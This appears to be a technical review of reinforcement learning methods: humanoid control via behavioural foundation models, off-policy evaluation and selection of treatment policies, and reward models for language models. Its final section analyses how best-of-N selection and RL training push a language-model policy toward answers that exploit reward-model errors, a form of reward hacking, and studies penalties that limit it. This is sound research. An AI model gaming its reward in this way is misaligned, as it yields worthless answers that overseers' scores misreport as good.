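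## Humanoid robots given a reward formula, and what search or a few trials add

Humanoids are a hard test for agents pretrained without rewards, because most ways of moving so many joints end in a fall. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a standard FB representation on a simulated humanoid with 69 control inputs. It learned to get roughly upright but not to stay there, and on reward tasks it reached only 10% of the return of agents trained separately for each task. METRA, a skill-discovery method, did even worse. Its policies fell over and lay still, and they satisfied the training objective just by lying in different positions.

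The team, most of whom work at Meta, largely overcame this by adding 8,902 recordings of people, about 29 hours in total, from the motion-capture collection AMASS. The clips show how bodies moved but contain no actions, rewards or task descriptions.

### Tying task vectors to human motion

Tirinzoni and colleagues turn each clip into a task vector by averaging the B values of its states. The policy for that vector should then visit the same states as the clip. To enforce this, they train a discriminator that takes a state and a task vector and estimates the probability D that the pair came from a clip and not from the agent's own practice. The agent receives an extra reward of

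log(D / (1 − D))

which is 2.2 if D is 0.9 and −2.2 if D is 0.1. A separate network Q predicts the discounted total of these extra rewards, and the policy favours actions with a high value of

F(s, a, z) · z + αQ(s, a, z)

where α sets the strength of the pull towards human movement. They call the method FB-CPR, for forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularisation. In skill discovery, the discriminator pushes skills apart. Here it pulls each policy towards particular clips.

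The agent practises in simulation for 30 million steps, using task vectors drawn 60% from clips, 20% from single states it has visited and 20% from random directions. Performance dropped substantially when it trained only on random directions. Training only on clips lowered performance on the reward tasks, presumably because some rewards require behaviour that no clip contains.

A user can still supply any reward function, but the resulting task vector selects from policies that all learned to move somewhat like the people in the clips. This helps when the reward leaves most of the behaviour open. In one test, the agent received a reward of 1 whenever its horizontal speed was above a threshold, regardless of direction or posture. It ran forwards naturally, probably because most runners in the clips do. TD3, the standard algorithm used for the per-task agents, found completely unnatural movements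 for such rewards.

Many of the test rewards include a penalty for large control inputs, but the task vector can't represent this penalty because B depends only on the state. The agent therefore avoids violent movements only to the extent that pretraining with the clips taught it to. When the best behaviour for a task is unlike anything in the clips, the extra reward steers the agent away from it.

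### Returns and human ratings

The test used 45 reward functions, each giving at most about 1 per step, over 300-step episodes. For each function, the agent computed a task vector from 100,000 states stored during training. Tirinzoni and colleagues weighted each state by exp(10r), where r is its reward, in addition to the usual multiplication by the reward. The exponential factor alone makes a state with a reward of 1 count about 148 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5. This weighting departs from the rule in the FB theorem, but they found it worked better than standard regression.

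The agent's average return was 152, against 250 for TD3. Its return was 61% of TD3's when averaged task by task. A larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, reached 72%. The comparison slightly favours TD3, because its score for each task is the best of five training runs. The table breaks down the smaller model's results.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | TD3 | FB-CPR | Share of TD3's return |
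|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 274 | 245 | 89% |
| Moving upright | 8 | 251 | 219 | 87% |
| Poses on the ground | 6 | 275 | 194 | 71% |
| Moving with the body low | 4 | 271 | 179 | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 267 | 153 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 211 | 75 | 48% |
| Rotating | 6 | 252 | 108 | 40% |
| Jumping | 1 | 91 | 35 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 251 | 41 | 16% |

The order mostly fits the idea that the recorded clips limit which movements a reward can select, since people in motion-capture studios walk far more often than they stand on their hands. The crawling average combines very different results. In one pair of tasks at the same body height, the agent earned 90% of TD3's return for holding a crawling pose but only 8% for crawling forwards at the target speed.

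Failures at arm raising are harder to explain by missing clips, since people often raise their arms. For holding both hands at medium height, the average return across five trained models was 87, with a standard deviation of 98. Some models could evidently do the task well, so the failures may come more from training or the choice of vector than from missing clips.

Choosing a policy by task vector was much faster than planning. A planner with access to the true simulator and reward scored 179, but needed at least 30 minutes per episode. The pretrained agent took about 12 seconds: seven to label states, three to compute the vector and two to act.

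Tirinzoni and colleagues also showed 50 people pairs of videos, one of TD3 and one of the pretrained agent. On the reward tasks, the raters judged the two to succeed about equally often, despite TD3's higher returns. Part of the gap in return therefore seems to come from details of the formulas that matter little to a person watching. The raters found the pretrained agent more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. Only the pretrained agent had trained on human motion, so this result is less surprising and doesn't show that TD3 would look unnatural if it used the same clips.

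### Writing a reward for a physical robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained the agent in simulation with 40 motion recordings, each several minutes long. To prepare it for real hardware, they randomly varied friction and body masses, pushed the simulated robot and added noise to its sensors. They also penalised abrupt actions, slipping feet and joints near their limits. Without these penalties, the real robot was highly unstable, although scores in simulation stayed about the same or improved.

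To specify a task, the user writes a function that gives each robot state a number between 0 and 1. One reward for standing requires the pelvis to be above 60 cm and the velocity to be zero. Others are for walking forwards at 0.7 metres per second, crouching with the pelvis about 25 cm above the ground, or holding the wrists more than a metre high. Users can also add rewards together, for example to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised.

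A program then draws 400,000 states from the simulated training data, computes the reward r(s) for each and averages r(s)B(s). The result is a task vector of 256 numbers. The robot's policy receives only this vector and recent sensor readings, which don't include pelvis height. The reward can still depend on pelvis height because the program evaluates it on simulated states, where the height is known. A reward for opening a door would not work, because the simulated states contain no door.

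Li and colleagues demonstrated walking, arm raising, sitting, crouching and combinations of these on the physical robot, showing the results in pictures without measuring returns. They did measure how well the robot followed recorded motions, which is a different task. The average joint error over six motions was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in the randomised simulation. This is evidence that the policies transfer to hardware with some loss, but how much return the robot loses on reward tasks is unknown.

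In simulation, Li and colleagues measured returns on 24 rewards, with a maximum of 500. The version built for the robot scored 222, or 207 in a second simulator. An idealised version that received the full state and trained without random variation scored 299. The robot version therefore lost 26% on reward tasks, compared with 2% on following motions and 11% on reaching poses. They suggest two reasons: the rewards are fairly sparse, so small errors reduce returns more, and the randomised training data may make the task vector less reliable.

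Their repeated tests support the second explanation. Each new sample of states gives a slightly different vector. For walking slowly forwards, the policies all did about equally well, but for standing still a few did very badly. On the real robot, different samples produced visibly different behaviours for the same arm-raising reward. Li and colleagues present this as useful variety, but it also means that a user who draws one sample doesn't know which behaviour to expect. Computing the vector from two separate samples and comparing the behaviours in simulation would reveal the problem before the robot moves.

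The quality of the policies also depends on where the labelled states come from. When Li and colleagues labelled the human recordings instead of the agent's experience, they got better policies for ordinary walking but worse ones for crouching, rotating and walking with the body low. The agent's experience contains more of these unusual movements.

### When a better vector is already there

A low return can mean that the model has no good policy for the task or that the formula gave the wrong task vector. To separate the two, Li and colleagues first trained models with task vectors of different lengths. The average return rose from 214 with 32 numbers to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. They then used the cross-entropy method to search for better vectors for selected tasks, trying 1,024 vectors in each of 20 rounds and running the policies in simulation. After the search, the model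 with the longest vectors matched or beat the models with 32 and 256 numbers, even on tasks where it had first done badly. The model therefore already had good policies for those tasks, but averaging r(s)B(s) had failed to find them.

Tu and colleagues explain that a vector can reproduce the reward well and still be wrong, because its quality also depends on which states the selected policy visits. In the corridor, a small error at the door matters more than the same error in a cell that the robot never enters. Their method widens the gap between high- and low-reward states without calculating these visits, so it corrects the problem only indirectly, and the best strength for the correction depends on how sparse the reward is.

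### Searching with stored data only

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, use the visits directly. For each candidate vector z, they estimate how much more often its policy visits a state than the stored data do:

w(s) = (1 − γ) E[F(s₀, a₀, z)] · B(s)

The average is over starting states s₀ and the first actions a₀ that the policy would take there. Multiplying w(s) by the reward and averaging over the data estimates the policy's return times 1 − γ. In the corridor, if every cell is equally common in the data and γ is 0.9, the right-going skill has w values of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.45 and 4.05. On the door task, this gives an average of 4.05 / 5 = 0.81, which matches the true return of 8.1 times 0.1.

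The search starts from FB's usual vector and changes it in small steps that raise this estimate. One penalty keeps the vector close to its starting point, and another keeps w from becoming extreme, since a few states with huge weights would make the estimate unreliable. The method also forces w to be positive and clips its large values. It needs some starting states but doesn't need to run the policy from them.

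With a perfect FB model, this search would gain nothing. The average of w times reward equals (1 − γ) E[F(s₀, a₀, z)] · E[B(s)r(s)], and by the FB theorem, the policy for z = E[B(s)r(s)] already maximises this quantity. Any improvement must therefore come from correcting the effects of errors in F and B. But the search uses the same F and B to estimate returns, so it can start to exploit those errors if it runs for too long. This fits Asadulaev and colleagues' finding that fewer search steps worked better.

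On 16 simulated control tasks, the search raised FB's average return from 592.5 to 627.2, or 6%, with gains on every task. The largest relative gain was on making the cheetah run, from 125 to 190. Returns on several walker tasks were already close to their limit and barely changed.

The results on eight maze and manipulation tasks are much less convincing. Average success rose from 45% to 47%, but only because success on a puzzle task went from 0% to 14%. Without the puzzle, the average fell very slightly. In the two large-maze tasks, success fell from 68% to 63% and from 36% to 30%. The usual vector may be too poor a starting point in these tasks, because their rewards are sparse and the search stays near where it began.

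### Searching by acting

A robot that can make some trial runs can measure what its networks would otherwise have to predict. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from the task vector chosen without interaction and improve it over 300 episodes, leaving the pretrained policy network unchanged. Asadulaev and colleagues describe and test both of their methods.

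ReLA corrects for the part of the reward that the features can't express, like the warehouse bonus for carrying both crates. As the robot acts, a small extra network learns to predict the return from that missing part. ReLA adds this prediction to the model's estimate and moves the vector in the direction that raises the total.

LoLA draws vectors from a normal distribution around the original choice and runs each one's policy for a fixed number of steps. It adds up the rewards the robot receives during those steps and uses the pretrained model only to estimate the rewards that would follow. It then shifts the distribution towards the vectors that did best. Longer runs rely less on the model's predictions, but they take more time and give noisier results. The method also needs to restart the environment from stored states, which is easy in simulation but often impractical on a real robot.

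The table shows how these methods did in the tests by Asadulaev and colleagues.

| Method | Runs in the environment | Return, 16 control tasks | Success, 8 maze and manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB's original vector | None | 592.5 | 45% |
| Search on stored data | None | 627.2 | 47% |
| LoLA | Yes | 616.9 | 42% |
| ReLA | Yes | 585.8 | 39% |

LoLA gained 4% on the control tasks. ReLA lost 1% on average, but its results varied widely. It raised the four-legged robot's return for standing from 610 to 846 but lowered the walker's return for walking from 922 to 590. Oddly, methods with access to real rewards often ended up worse than their starting point. The settings may not have suited them, and the developers of a competing method ran the tests. A user who runs trials would notice a drop in return and could go back to the original vector.

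Trials are most clearly worthwhile when the robot or its surroundings have changed since pretraining. Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to the G1's torso and had it balance on one leg. With the original vector, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then searched for a better vector with the cross-entropy method, adding a reward for keeping the right foot off the ground, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. A search on the old data could not have measured the effect of the weight, because the robot had never carried it.

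### When nobody can label the states in advance

All these methods first compute a task vector from labelled states. A formula makes labelling easy, but a person judging one state per second would need 111 hours to label the 400,000 states that Li and colleagues use. Rupf and colleagues therefore question the assumption that labels are available before the agent acts. Bagot and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody can label states in advance for rewards that appear only when the agent acts.

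The alternative is online task inference, in which the agent works out the task from the rewards it receives while acting. It learns the rewards only of the states it visits, so it has to choose its behaviour carefully. Suppose the corridor robot has found no reward in cells 2, 3 and 4. If it assumes that the unvisited cells also have no reward, it has no reason to move and will never find out whether the task is at the door or the charger.

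OpTI-BFM, the method of Rupf and colleagues, avoids this by being optimistic. It keeps track of all the task vectors consistent with the rewards so far and acts on the one with the highest predicted return. If the rewards at the two ends could each be as high as 1, the robot could get a return of up to 8.1 by going to either end, so it goes to one of them. If it finds no reward at the door, the method rules out the vectors that place one there, and the robot tries the charger in the next episode. With noisy rewards, the range of plausible vectors shrinks more gradually as the robot collects more data.

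Algorithms for linear bandits work this way. In a linear bandit, each choice gives a reward that is a noisy weighted sum of known features. Rupf and colleagues use the connection to prove that, for a version that updates its vector only at the start of each episode, total expected regret grows no faster than d√n, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the length of the task vector and n is the number of episodes. Ignoring those factors, the bound doubles if the vector is twice as long or if there are four times as many episodes, and in the second case the bound on average regret per episode halves.

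The guarantee depends on a well-trained model, because the agent uses the model's predictions to choose the most promising vector. It also assumes that the agent can always find that vector exactly. Rupf and colleagues report that the method works well even when some of their assumptions fail. However, their bound measures regret against the policy the model selects for the correct task vector, so if that policy is poor, the robot can identify the task correctly and still perform it badly.

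## Ranking finished policies from logged data

Sometimes a user, such as a hospital choosing between treatment policies, must deploy one of several finished policies without testing any of them. The user has a log of what an earlier policy or a person did in each situation and what reward followed, but no reward formula.

A reward formula can score any stored state, but a log contains rewards only for the actions taken by the policy that produced it, called the behaviour policy. Where a candidate policy would have acted differently, the log lacks the reward for its action. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from another policy's log, and offline policy selection uses these estimates to choose among candidates.

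### A rare action that reverses the ranking

A warehouse arm picks up boxes and bags with either a suction cup or a claw and earns a reward of 1 for each successful pick. The table shows its log of 1,000 picks.

| Item and tool | Picks | Success rate | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, suction | 450 | 90% | 89% |
| Box, claw | 50 | 60% | 73% |
| Bag, claw | 490 | 70% | 69% |
| Bag, suction | 10 | 20% | 84% |

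Policy A uses suction on boxes and the claw on bags. Policy B uses suction on everything. If the logged success rates are accurate, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 55%.

The direct method trains a reward model on the log and averages its predictions for the actions each policy would take. The model in the table is a least-squares fit that adds one effect for the item and one for the tool. Suction beats the claw on boxes, so the model predicts that it will on bags too. Only ten picks contradict that prediction, so they barely affect the fit. The model estimates 79% for A and 86% for B, which reverses the ranking. A neural network could represent each combination separately, but it would also have to extrapolate for any combination with almost no data.

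Importance weighting needs no reward model. It multiplies each logged reward by the probability that the candidate would take the logged action, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy took it. The arm used suction on 2% of bags and policy B always does, so each of the ten logged suction picks on bags gets a weight of 50. The weighted rewards average 80% for A and 55% for B, both correct, but one more success among those ten picks would raise B's estimate by five percentage points. If the log had no suction picks on bags, the plain average would give B 45%, as if every bag failed. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of picks, and would give B 90%, as if it succeeded on bags as often as on boxes.

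The doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. It averages

q(x, π) + (π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)) × (r − q(x, a))

over the log, where x is the item, a the logged action, r its reward, π the candidate and π_b the behaviour policy. The reward model's prediction is q(x, a), and q(x, π) is its prediction for the candidate's own choice. For policy B, the model gives 86.5% and the weighted errors subtract 31.5 points, which leaves 55%. *GrowthHacker* (2025), which uses language-model agents to tune such estimators, notes that the result is unbiased if either the reward model or the behaviour probabilities are right. A good reward model also makes the estimate less noisy, because the weights multiply only its errors. Here, though, the correction still depends on ten picks.

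### Decisions over many steps

When a task has many steps, importance weighting multiplies the ratios from every step, and the weights become extreme. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a sepsis simulator with eight treatment combinations and generated a log of 10,000 records by choosing treatments at random. A policy that always picks the same treatment in a given state would match all five steps of a record only once in 32,768 records on average. Tang and Wiens therefore softened each policy by giving a total of 1% probability to the treatments it would not choose. A matching treatment then multiplies a record's weight by 7.9 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.011, so a few records still dominate the estimate.

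Another option is to learn a model of the environment from the log and run each candidate inside it. Fitted Q-evaluation instead learns Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following the candidate policy π. It starts with Q at zero and repeatedly fits a network to the targets

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

over all logged steps. Each round extends the estimate one step further into the future. The average of Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states is the policy's estimated return.

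The reward r and next state s′ come from the log, but the candidate policy chooses the action π(s′), which may not be in the log. An overestimate of that action's value spreads to earlier steps, as it does in FB training. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, in their tests of fitted Q-evaluation, rejected any policy whose estimate exceeded the highest possible return by more than 100, because estimates for policies that the log covers poorly can grow without limit.

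Fitted Q-evaluation also takes a lot of computation, because it trains a new series of networks for every candidate. With Tang and Wiens's 96 candidates and 20 rounds each, that is 1,920 fits. Importance weighting needs only one model of the behaviour policy for all candidates, and a learned environment also has to be fitted only once.

### Ranking 96 treatment policies

Tang and Wiens produced their candidates by varying the policy network's size, the learning rate and the length of training. The reward was 1 if a simulated patient survived and −1 if the patient died. They scored the policies on a second log of 10,000 records with randomly chosen treatments, compared the scores with the true returns from the simulator, and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

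| Method | Rank correlation with true returns |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Importance weighting | 0.74 |
| Learned environment | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, with fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |

The doubly robust estimate ranked policies worse than either of its components, and the policy it ranked first sometimes lost more than 0.5 in return. Its guarantee concerns bias, and an unbiased estimate can still rank policies badly if it is noisy. Scoring each policy by its own return prediction from training worked worst, with a correlation below 0.3.

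Tang and Wiens also tried a two-stage procedure. They used importance weighting to narrow 96 candidates to the top 24, then used fitted Q-evaluation to choose among those. This lost no more return than running fitted Q-evaluation on all 96 and took about a quarter of the computation. With only 500 records, the first stage became unreliable.

The conditions were favourable for ranking. Random treatment covers every action well, whereas doctors rarely try treatments they think are wrong. The candidate policies also differed greatly because a sixth of them had only one round of training, which probably made much of the ranking easy.

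### Right order, wrong values

The learned environment gave almost every policy a value near zero, yet its ranking was reasonable. An error that shifts or shrinks all estimates equally doesn't change their order. If the true returns are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, estimates of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 are poor but lead to the right choice. Errors that differ between policies can change the order, as in the suction example.

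Studies of policy selection report ranking measures as well as the error in the estimated values. Rank correlation compares the estimated order with the true one and runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. Regret at k is the true return of the best candidate minus that of the best policy among the k with the highest estimated values, so regret at 1 is the return lost by deploying the top-ranked policy.

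A method can do well on rank correlation and badly on regret at 1, or the reverse. If it puts the worst of 100 policies first and the other 99 in the correct order, the rank correlation is 0.94 but regret at 1 is as large as possible. If it puts the best policy first and the rest in reverse order, the correlation is −0.94 but the regret is zero.

In Tang and Wiens's study, every method had a regret at 5 close to zero. This is useful if the user can test the top five policies or compare them by a better method, but a user who must deploy one immediately still doesn't know which of the five to choose.

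### Does selection need less data than evaluation?

Liu and colleagues prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that picking the best policy is, in the worst case, no easier than measuring how good each one is.

The proof uses a selection method to estimate a policy's return. Suppose the return is between 0 and 100. The proof adds a first decision to the task, where one action ends the episode with a reward of 50 and the other starts the original task. The selection method then chooses between a policy that takes the 50 and one that starts the task and follows the policy being evaluated. If it picks the first, the unknown return is at most about 50, so the next comparison uses a reward of 25. Seven comparisons narrow the range to less than 1, apart from the selection method's own error. The added decision requires no new data from the original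 task, so any selection method that needs little data could also evaluate policies with little data. In some environments, however, evaluation requires a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length, so selection can't be done with little data there either.

Despite this result, choosing the best policy can be easier than measuring its return. If all candidates have the same return, for example, any choice is correct, but measuring that return may still be difficult.

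Liu and colleagues also identify conditions under which selection can need less data than fitted Q-evaluation. Many algorithms produce, along with each policy, an estimate q(s, a) of the best possible return after each action. If q is exact, it equals the expected reward plus the highest q in the next state. The Bellman error is the average squared gap between the two sides, and the selection rule picks the candidate with the smallest gap. The regret is then at most

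2H √(C(ε_sub + ε_est))

where H is the number of steps and ε_sub is the smallest Bellman error among the candidates. Only ε_est, the error in measuring the gaps, shrinks with more data. C limits how much more often any candidate, or an optimal policy, takes an action in a state than the log does.

The guarantee is therefore useful only if the log covers both optimal behaviour and the candidates' behaviour, and if some candidate's q is nearly exact. Measuring the gap is then an ordinary regression problem that the user can tune on held-out data. A nearly exact q has gaps close to zero everywhere, so even a small network can learn them from few examples.

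The second condition matters because a policy can be optimal while its q is badly wrong. Multiplying the exact q by 100 leaves the best action in every state unchanged but creates a large Bellman error. The rule would rank a slightly noisy q with a worse policy above this scaled q, no matter how much data was available.

On two small control tasks, Liu and colleagues' Bellman-error method often beat fitted Q-evaluation when the log was small. Fitted Q-evaluation did very well with large logs that covered all the candidate policies. The most reliable procedure used fitted Q-evaluation to shortlist ten and Bellman error to choose among them. On the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, neither method consistently beat choosing a policy at random.

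### Better results on Atari, at a price

*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results on Atari with a similar method. The table gives a score for each method's five top-ranked policies, from 0 (the five worst candidates) to 100 (the five best).

| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
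| Bellman error, by regression | 95 | 81 | 69 | 65 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 98 | 41 | 53 | 34 |
| Importance weighting | 66 | 37 | 43 | 24 |

Their logs had 12.5 million steps, compared with one million in Liu and colleagues' test. Their candidates also included larger networks with low Bellman errors, and selection became much worse without them. The results therefore fit the theory. The method took almost a week per log on six high-end graphics processors. The scores for fitted Q-evaluation come from one log per game instead of three.

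Zitovsky and colleagues also show that fitted Q-evaluation depends heavily on its settings. On a bicycle-balancing task, the three policies it ranked highest scored 0.24 or 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the learning algorithm it used. On a simulated mobile-health task, they scored 0 or 0.98. It also tended to rank policies higher if they came from the same algorithm as its estimates. A user with only a log has no straightforward way to tell which setting is good, so the correlation of 0.89 in the sepsis simulator is a poor guide to other tasks.

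### Choosing a shortlist under uncertainty

A single score per policy leaves out how uncertain the score is. Suppose one policy is known to return 5, a second is known to return 4.9, and a third is equally likely to return 0 or 9. Ranking by average or by a cautious lower bound puts the third policy last. But if the user can test two policies before deploying one, testing the first and third is better than testing the first two, because the better of the first and third returns either 5 or 9, an average of 7, while the first two return at most 5.

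*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) proposes BayesDICE for such cases. For each policy, BayesDICE estimates how often the policy would visit each state and action relative to the log, a ratio much like those in Asadulaev and colleagues' search. It learns a distribution of plausible ratios instead of a single one. Weighting the logged rewards by a draw from this distribution gives one plausible return for the policy, and the spread over many draws shows how uncertain the return is. The user picks a measure, such as regret at 2, and the method looks for the ranking that does best on it across the draws.

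In tests on a two-action problem and a simulated reaching arm, matching the ranking method to the evaluation measure worked best. Ranking by lower bound almost always did worse than ranking by average. A lower bound can still help someone avoid a disaster, but it is a poor way to choose which policies to test. The tasks were small. The method also treats the uncertainty about each policy as independent, although all the estimates come from the same log and may share its errors.

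### What a few trials add

Konyushkova and colleagues start from fitted Q-evaluation and add a limited number of real trials. Their method treats both the estimate from logged data and each trial's result as noisy measurements of a policy's return. It assumes that policies that choose similar actions in the logged states have similar returns, so one trial updates the estimates for many policies. It next tries the policy with the best combination of high estimated return and high uncertainty.

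On four simulated manipulation tasks with 200 candidate policies, fewer than 100 trials cut regret by more than half compared with choosing from the logged estimates alone. Spreading the trials evenly and ignoring the log led to worse choices than using only the log, because single episodes were very noisy. Raising the number of candidates from 25 to 200 hardly affected the method's results, since the added policies behaved much like the existing ones.

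On a real robot arm that stacks objects, the logged estimates already ranked the policies very well, and the method improved on them within 200 evaluations. Each evaluation covered five groups of objects, so this could mean close to 1,000 stacking attempts. Trials also can't always make up for poor initial estimates. Some estimators' scores were negatively correlated with the true ranking, and ignoring those scores could give better results than including them.

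### Small logs and real patients in 2026

Which method is most accurate may depend on the amount of data. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared estimators on logs of only 4 to 160 episodes. The table gives the average error in the estimated return, whose scale differs by domain.

| Method | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Sepsis |
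|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.98 | 2.33 | 13.25 | 0.47 |
| Learned environment | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| InCOPE | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Fitted Q-evaluation, the best method in Tang and Wiens's study, had the largest error of these four in three domains. Yu and colleagues measured only the error in the estimated values, so it may still have ranked policies well.

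InCOPE, Yu and colleagues' own method, is a network trained on thousands of synthetic decision problems with known answers. It takes a new log and a policy and estimates the policy's expected return. Like FRE, it depends on its training problems. When Yu and colleagues replaced most of the rewards in those problems with random numbers, its error on tumour treatment rose from 0.66 to 3.83. On grid navigation, a version that did not use the log had an error of 0.81, against 0.79 for the full method, so much of the accuracy there came from prior knowledge. InCOPE also works only for problems with a finite number of states and actions.

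Choosing and tuning the estimator is still a central challenge, according to *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026). One recent method for this, LSTD-Tournament (2025), compares candidate value functions in pairs and uses the candidates to test one another, so there is no separate network to tune.

With real patients, nobody can check the ranking against true returns. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, built a policy in which a language model proposes doses and a separate network picks among them. They scored it on the records of 500 intensive-care patients kept out of training. The doubly robust estimate put it 0.214 above the doctors' policy, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300, and fitted Q-evaluation agreed. They trust this agreement more than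 either estimate alone because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons.

Survival counts as 1 and death as −1, so if the whole gain came from survival, it would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, when only about 15 per 100 died. An effect that large is a reason to suspect that both estimates are too high. Both use the same records, so both would be wrong if doctors chose treatments using signs of illness that the records leave out. The interval also does not account for error in the fitted models, because Pei and colleagues resampled the patients without retraining the models.

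## Choosing language-model answers and policies with a reward model

A language model is also a policy, whose state is the prompt and whose action is a whole answer. It acts once, so the return is the reward for that answer. No formula measures how helpful an answer is, and a log has ratings only for answers that people have already read. Developers therefore train a reward model on human comparisons and use its scores in place of new human judgements.

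### From comparisons to scores

Here people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips of behaviour, and the reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe the standard way to train it in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, which gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

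exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

If the scores are 2 and 1, this probability is 73%. If they are 5 and 1, it is 98%. Training adjusts the network to lower the average of

log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

over all the comparisons. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the loss. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so if an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, the scores don't show which answer is better. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of test prompts on which the preferred answer gets the highest score. This also compares only answers to the same prompt.

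### One error, three uses

Developers use a reward model's scores to pick one answer out of several, to rank whole models, and to train a policy. The same scoring error does different amounts of damage in each case. Suppose that for some prompt, 1% of a model's answers are worthless but get the top score of 1, while all its other answers correctly score 0.5.

In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. This involves running the policy, but a discarded answer only uses computing time, whereas a robot might fall during a failed trial. If one answer in 100 is faulty, the chance that at least one of N answers is faulty is 1 − 0.99^N, and the selection picks a faulty answer whenever there is one. The table also shows the result if one answer in 10,000 is faulty.

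| Answers drawn | 1% faulty | 0.01% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 8,192 | over 99.9% | 56% |

Developers rank models by their average score over many answers. The faulty answers make up 1% of the total, and each one scores 1 when it should score 0, so they raise the average by only 0.01.

During training, the policy gives more and more of the answers that score above its average. Without a penalty, it would end up giving only the faulty ones. Developers usually subtract from the reward r a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β). With β at 0.5, the share of faulty answers rises from 1% to 2.7%. With β at 0.1 it reaches 60%, and with β at 0.05 more than 99%.

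### Small error, large regret

The reward model in this example scores 99% of the answers correctly, and its average squared error is 0.01. A policy that follows it can still get none of the available reward. Researchers call this error-regret mismatch. The error is small on the answers the language model usually gives, but selection or training moves the policy to answers where the error is large.

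Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much regret a given error allows. They take one prompt and define ε² as the average squared error of the scores over answers from the base model, the model that writes the candidates. For any other policy π, they measure how far it has moved by

C(π) = E[π(y) / π_base(y)]

where the average is over the answers y that π gives. The value is 1 if π is the base model itself. If π gives only the faulty answers, each is 100 times as likely as before, so C is 100.

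The average error over the answers of π is then at most √(C(π) ε²). In the example, this bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which equals the policy's actual error. For a policy with a C of 4, the bound would be 0.2. C serves much the same purpose as the coverage number K in the regret bound for the EPIC distance between reward functions.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues compare the selected answer with the answers of any better policy π*. They assume that true rewards and scores lie between 0 and R_max, that ε² is at most 1, and that N is large enough for the candidates to include answers like those of π*. Up to a constant factor, the regret is then at most

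R_max C(π*) log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer with a badly inflated score. If R_max is 1, C(π*) is 10 and ε is 0.01, then ignoring the constant, the two terms are equal at about 280 answers, where the bound is 0.33.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a tighter proof couldn't remove the second term, because for any large enough N there are cases where best-of-N has a regret of roughly √(N ε²). A user can't easily choose N to avoid this, since the best N depends on the prompt and on an error that the user doesn't know. In the theorem, ε is also the error on the specific prompt being answered, and a low average error on the training prompts doesn't guarantee a low error on a new one.

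### Staying close to the base model

Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method has cases where its regret is at least a quarter of √(C(π*) ε²). With the numbers above, √(C(π*) ε²) is 0.03, about a tenth of the best-of-N bound, which leaves room for a better method.

They propose one called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N answers and finds a threshold λ such that the average of

max(0, (r − λ) / β)

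over those answers is 1. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and returns the first one it accepts. The top-scoring answer therefore has an advantage but doesn't automatically win.

This rule approximates the best policy under a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the change in each answer's probability. With β at 0.1, the threshold in the example is 0.405, and the faulty answers rise from 1% to 6% of the total, compared with 60% under the KL penalty. The two penalties have different units, so equal values of β are not equally strict, but their worst cases also differ. With scores from 0 to 1 and β at 0.1, the chi-squared penalty lets an answer become at most about 11 times as likely as before, while the KL penalty allows a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

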